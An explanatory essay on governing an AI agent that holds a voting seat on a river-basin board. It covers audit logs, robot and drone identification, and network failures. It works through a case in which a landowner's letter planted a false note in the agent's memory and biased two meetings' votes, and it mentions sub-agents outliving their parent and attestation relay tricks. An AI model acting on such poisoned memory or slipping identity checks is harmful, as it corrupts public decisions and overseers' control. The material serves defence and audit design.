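The board would do best to combine the methods by sealing the full record, letting one inspector from each side examine a sample after every meeting, and publishing a summary that the inspectors have compared with the original. The summary should give the vote, the agent's stated reasons, the model version, a list of the documents and the number of times the contractor ran the agent. The system should also log which entries each inspector opened.

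Privacy may also require the board to delete old material. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries and logs the erasure, but keeps the entries' hashes and the decisions so that the chain still passes its checks. The board can therefore delete a resident's letter and still verify the rest of the log. It should wait until the deadline for challenging a decision has passed, or it may erase evidence it needs to correct a mistake.

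### Correcting two compromised meetings

In early September, the auditor finds a false note in the agent's memory. A letter from a landowner had planted it before the June meeting, and it made the agent favour farms until the contractor replaced the memory file in August. The agent voted at two meetings during that time.

**Suspension.** The secretary suspends the seat the same day, without waiting for the chair or the contractor, and revokes the agent's credentials. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can continue to run after the agent that started them has stopped, so they must be shut down too. The contractor must not repair anything until the auditor has copied the machine and its logs. The eight human members meet within a few days to confirm or lift the suspension. The contractor can give its side but has no say in the decision.

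The auditor must also check that only two meetings were affected. As Bindschaedler and colleagues explain, a tamper-evident log can protect entries made before an attacker takes over the machine, but it can't guarantee that later entries are true. This attacker changed only a note, but until the auditor rules out a wider intrusion, the auditor needs other records to support the contractor's log for June and July. To check the May meeting, the auditor searches that month's memory file for the false note and compares the file's hash with the one the secretary kept. If the file is missing, the board should treat the May meeting as compromised too.

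**Recounting the votes.** The secretary works out the result of every motion from the two meetings for each way the ninth seat could have acted. A tied motion fails.

| Motion | Human votes | Ninth seat for | No ninth vote | Ninth seat against | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: repair gauge three | 8–0 | Carried | Carried | Carried | Carried 9–0 |
| 14: cut the August release to irrigators | 4–4 | Carried | Lost | Lost | Lost 4–5 |
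| 16: grant a farm a ten-year licence | 4–4 | Carried | Lost | Lost | Carried 5–4 |
| 17: pay for a fish survey (one member absent) | 4–3 | Carried | Carried | Lost | Lost 4–4 |
| 18: lower the wetlands' minimum flow next year | 6–2 | Carried | Carried | Carried | Carried 7–2 |

Removing the ninth vote would be misleading. Motion 14 would still be lost, as if the attack had made no difference, but an agent with a clean memory might have voted for it and carried it. The board should treat a result as safe only if it is the same in all three columns. Motion 12 passes this test, so its result stands, while Motions 14, 16 and 17 fail.

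**Reopening decisions.** Motion 18 also passes the test, but some of the six members who supported it relied on the agent's forecast that the wetlands would cope. A recount can't remove the effect of that forecast on their votes. The secretary should look for every paper the agent wrote for the two meetings, and for later papers that used them. If one of these papers gave members an important reason for a decision, and no independent evidence supports that reason, the board should reopen the decision.

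The human members therefore vote again on motions 16, 17 and 18 after the water authority's hydrologist replaces the agent's forecasts. The ninth seat stays empty, so a tied motion again fails. Until the new vote, the farm can't take extra water under its new licence. The board can't vote on motion 14 again in the same form because August is over, but it can decide whether to reduce later releases to irrigators and send more water to the wetlands.

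The auditor could also rerun the agent on the original files without the false note. If it supports motion 14 in 17 of 20 runs, the board still shouldn't record the missing vote as a yes, because nobody can know which run would have counted, and the members might have argued differently if they had read a different paper. But the reruns are useful evidence about who lost money because of the attack.

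**Compensation.** The board's rules make the water authority answerable for everything the agent does in the seat, so the authority pays first. Suppose a trout farm downstream shows that the cut would have saved it $25,000 in August. The authority should pay the full $25,000, because the reruns suggest that motion 14 would probably have passed. Reducing the payment to 85%, or $21,250, because three of the 20 runs went the other way would reward the authority for choosing an erratic agent, since it would owe less the less consistent the agent was.

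The authority can then recover the money from the landowner if the false claim was deliberate, and from the contractor if it broke its contract by saving the claim as a fact. The trout farm shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault before it is compensated.

If the board withdraws the ten-year licence, the authority should reimburse the farm for any pumps it bought in good faith, unless the farm was behind the letter. The authority should also fund the restoration of the wetlands, which have no owner to compensate. If it raised all this money through water bills, residents would be paying for damage done to them, so the rule on insurance or a reserve should also apply to a voting seat.

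## Identifying a robot and whoever controls it

Suppose the board renews the trial vote the next spring, and the contractor offers to send a robot to the meetings. The robot would sit in the ninth chair, listen, speak and raise a hand to vote. Some members like the idea because they could at last see who they were dealing with.

A body makes a robot easier to identify in some ways. The secretary can count the robots in the room, read their serial numbers and notice if one leaves. A false identity would also cost as much as a robot, rather than the $2 it cost in the consultation.

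The robot in the chair may be controlled from somewhere else. It could be little more than a microphone, a speaker and some motors, connected to a model in a distant data centre. The contractor could replace that model overnight without touching the robot. One model could also control five robots, which would look like five participants. A person with a headset could instead be choosing every word the robot says.

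### From the body to the water authority

Before counting the robot's vote as the ninth seat's, the secretary has to verify four links.

| Link | What the secretary checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Body to hardware key | The robot in the room signs a new random number with a key in its secure chip | Somebody moves the chip to another body, or the robot forwards the number to a machine elsewhere |
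| Key to software | The chip signs a report of the software that is running | The report covers the robot's own computer but not the remote model |
| Software to controller | The robot reports whether the approved agent or a person is in control | A person dictates sentences through the agent |
| Controller to responsible principal | A current credential from the water authority names the agent, the robot and the contractor | The contractor has passed the work to another firm |

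Anyone can copy a serial number onto another robot, but a key that never leaves a secure chip in the robot is much harder to copy. The seat's own key is protected the same way, inside its signing device. A dishonest contractor could still bring an unregistered robot and have it relay the secretary's random number to the registered one for signing. To prevent this, the secretary can connect to the chip by cable and time the reply. Signals travel at most 300 metres in a microsecond, so a chip that answers fast enough can't be in another town. The secretary should also check the seal over the chip, and repeat the whole test after any repair.

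The chip's report is a form of attestation, and the remote model needs its own. Otherwise, the secretary would know which software passed on the words but not which model produced them.

**Signed updates.** The robot should reject any software update that its maker hasn't signed. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip should record the newest version installed and block any older one. For a voting seat, the robot could also require the secretary's signature, which would stop the contractor from changing the software the night before a vote. An urgent repair might then have to wait for that signature, and the seat should stay empty until the repair is done.

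**Disclosure of remote human operation.** A technician may need to steer the robot away from a fire exit, which doesn't affect the board's decisions, but choosing the robot's words or vote does. The robot should have a light that its control hardware switches on whenever a person takes over, and the log should name that person. The light won't come on if a technician types "say that you support the motion" into the agent's instructions. The secretary can detect that only by comparing the agent's inputs with the outside record described earlier.

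### What drones broadcast

The United States requires Remote ID for most drones, a working example of public identification for machines. Operators who don't comply have risked fines or the loss of their pilot certificates since 16 March 2024, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024).

*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists what a standard drone must broadcast: a serial number or temporary session ID, the positions of the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time, and whether there is an emergency. The drone sends this message at least once a second over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.

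If the message is true, anyone nearby with a suitable phone can learn the drone's number and its operator's location, but not the operator's name. Only authorised government users can connect the number to the FAA's registration records, as McNabb (2026) explains in *FAA’s DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight*. This protects operators' privacy while letting the police find them. The message also doesn't show whether a person or a program is flying the drone.

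This works only if the police can use the system. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026, the FAA had built an interface to its records, but the Justice Department had chosen not to take part. GAO was also still waiting for an update on a police app that the Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish by August 2025.

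Many registered drones don't have Remote ID. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) gives FAA figures from April 2025, more than a year after enforcement began. Remote ID appeared on 207,665 of 415,095 registrations under the rules that cover commercial flights (50%) and on 139,166 of 456,169 recreational ones (31%). These figures don't show how many flights break the rule, because some registered drones may never fly, and others may fly only in areas where the FAA doesn't require Remote ID. ASSURE's sensors couldn't count those violations either, because they detect only drones that broadcast.

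### False positions

A drone can also broadcast a false position. In *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out that free software and cheap hardware are enough to do this. It is unclear how often people do it in practice.

A signature would at least stop strangers from using another drone's number. *TBRD* (2025) describes a system that keeps the keys in protected hardware on a mobile device. The drone authenticates each message with a key that it reveals shortly afterwards, when it is too late to forge a message with it. This takes 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for an ordinary signature, which is too slow for a message every second. But as Dickerson and colleagues note, a drone with a valid key can still sign a false position.

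They therefore compare the claimed position with the strength of the signal at several receivers. In their model, apart from random variation, the strength in decibels is

strength = β − 10γ log₁₀ d.

Here d is the distance from the drone to the receiver, β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades with distance. If γ is 2, doubling the distance reduces the strength by about 6 decibels. Suppose a drone is 200 metres from receiver A and 400 metres from receiver B, but claims the opposite. If the claim were true, the signal would be about 6 decibels weaker at A than at B. Instead it is about 6 decibels stronger, a discrepancy of about 12 decibels.

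The receivers have to estimate both β and γ, so checking a hovering drone takes at least four receivers. A false position far from the true one can also be hard to detect. If the drone reports that it is 20 kilometres from A and 20.2 from B, the two distances are almost equal, but a γ of about 139 would still explain the 6-decibel difference. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in some directions, even an enormous false displacement can pass every test that accepts any value of β and γ.

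A practical system could reject such an absurd γ. It could also flag as suspicious any drone that claimed to be 20 kilometres away, since ASSURE puts the range of Remote ID detection at about 10 miles (16 kilometres) or less. The new test has been tried only in simulations, so its accuracy among real buildings and trees is unknown.

The board can learn from the American rules on failed drone identification, though it doesn't need radio receivers to locate a robot sitting in front of it. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require that a drone be unable to take off if its Remote ID equipment isn't working, and that it monitor the equipment until shutdown. If the broadcast stops in flight, eCFR's *Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft* requires the person at the controls to land as soon as practicable. Likewise, the robot should vote only after its identification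 checks pass, and should lose its vote if they later fail.

### China's codes for humanoid robots

On 22 May 2026, a standards committee backed by China's industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* reports that two characters identify the country, four the maker, six the product type and 17 the individual robot.

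*China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that the specification requires a code for every humanoid robot. According to a later Xinhua report, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies by 9 June. The code must stay the same for the robot's life. Anyone who replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must link the robot to its code again and retest it. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, said that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a faulty product caused an accident.

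It is less clear how strictly China will enforce the scheme. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *China va elibera în premieră cărți de identitate pentru roboții umanoizi* describes a rule of "no code, no market access". Xinhua's June report says that every humanoid robot sold or used in China must be on file, but it mentions no penalty and calls large-scale adoption the next challenge.

Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) says that people who meet a robot on the street can scan its "ID card" to see its maker, product type and production date. This may not be possible yet, because the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) still expected dedicated ID cards "in the future".

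A code like this would tell the river-basin board which body was in the ninth chair, but it would not identify the AI model or whoever was controlling the robot. The rule on repairs is worth copying, but the board should extend it to software, because a new model can change the robot's vote far more than a new arm can.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

A robot keeps its code and its hardware key even when an intruder takes control. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth setup of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers said Unitree had stopped replying to them. After the disclosure, the company announced it had fixed most of the problems and would release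 the updates soon.

In February 2026, a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum cleaner found that he could reach about 7,000 machines belonging to other people. His login was genuine, but DJI's servers didn't properly check which robots it covered. DJI said it had already discovered the fault itself and had fixed it.

If an intruder replaced the software on the ninth seat's robot, the robot should fail its software check. But an intruder who used the ordinary remote controls might leave the software unchanged, and the robot would then pass. The robot should therefore accept commands only from named controllers with permission for that robot, and the contractor should disable any wireless setup before the meeting.

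### Ai-Da before a House of Lords committee

Ai-Da, a robot artist with a woman's face, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 11 October 2022 with Aidan Meller, the project's director. UK Parliament's *Communications Committee to hear from Ai-Da the robot artist* (2022) had announced an evidence session "with Ai-Da Robot", which might suggest that the robot was the witness.

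The official transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022), lists both Meller and Ai-Da under "Witnesses", but a footnote describes the robot as a "proxy witness for Mr Meller". The chair, Baroness Stowell, said the robot was providing evidence but was "not a witness in its own right", and told Meller that he was ultimately responsible for its statements.

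Meller said that his team had asked for the questions in advance because the language model gave better answers when it had more time. This wasn't a special favour to a robot, since TechnoLlama's *A visit to the House of Lords* (2022) reports that its writer, who gave evidence on the same day, also received questions beforehand.

The robot's session then differed because members put three substantive questions to Ai-Da but addressed their follow-ups to Meller. When one member asked whether the robot understood empathy, Meller replied that it "does not understand, full stop". He also had to interrupt the session to reset the robot.

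The transcript doesn't show whether anyone edited the answers or chose the best of several, or whether the robot produced them in the room or played back stored text. The committee could accept this because Meller took responsibility for everything and Ai-Da had no vote. If the robot in the ninth seat only gives advice, the board could use the same arrangement, with the water authority's official in Meller's place. The official would still have to disclose how the contractor prepared the answers.

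Ai-Da Robot's *The House of Lord’s Debate*, a page on the project's website, also quotes Ai-Da as having "concerns" about new technologies. The quote isn't in the transcript and may come from another occasion. A public body should keep its own record of what a robot says, as the committee did.

### The board's robot loses its connection

Suppose the board's robot attends the June meeting while the approved agent runs in the contractor's data centre. Every five seconds, the secretary's system receives a status message signed by both the agent and the robot's chip. The message also indicates whether a person is controlling the robot. When the chair calls a vote, the agent votes by sending a signed message. The robot also raises its hand, but only to show members how the seat voted, because anyone who controls the motors can raise a hand.

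| Time | What happens | Does the ninth seat's vote count? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The robot passes all four checks | Yes |
| 14:10:00 | The agent votes on motion 31, and status messages arrive before and after | Yes |
| 14:12:05 | The last valid status message arrives, and the network link then fails | No, from this moment |
| 14:14:00 | A technician takes over and raises the robot's hand for motion 32 | No |
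| 14:20:00 | The link returns, but the technician is still in control | No |
| 14:23:00 | The technician lets go, and the robot passes all four checks again | Yes, for later motions |

Votes the agent casts after the last valid status message must not count, even if nobody notices the failure until later. A vote counts only if valid messages arrive before and after it, no more than five seconds apart. If the agent had voted at 14:12:07, the secretary couldn't have confirmed who was in control, and the chair would have had to hold that vote again.

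The robot looks the same at 14:14 as it did at 14:10, but the technician could now be deciding how it votes. If the eight human members split four to four on motion 32, counting the robot's raised hand would wrongly carry the motion. The technician may know the agent's earlier position and honestly try to follow it, but the board appointed the agent to weigh what the members said at the meeting.

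The contractor might offer to install a small backup model in the robot for such failures. This model could keep the robot upright and tell the members that the connection had failed, but it couldn't vote because the board hasn't approved it as the participant.

If motion 32 can wait, the chair should adjourn until the link returns, give the agent a record of the discussion it missed, and then take the vote. If it can't wait, the eight people should decide it without the ninth seat. The minutes should record that the ninth seat was absent and that the technician raised the robot's hand.
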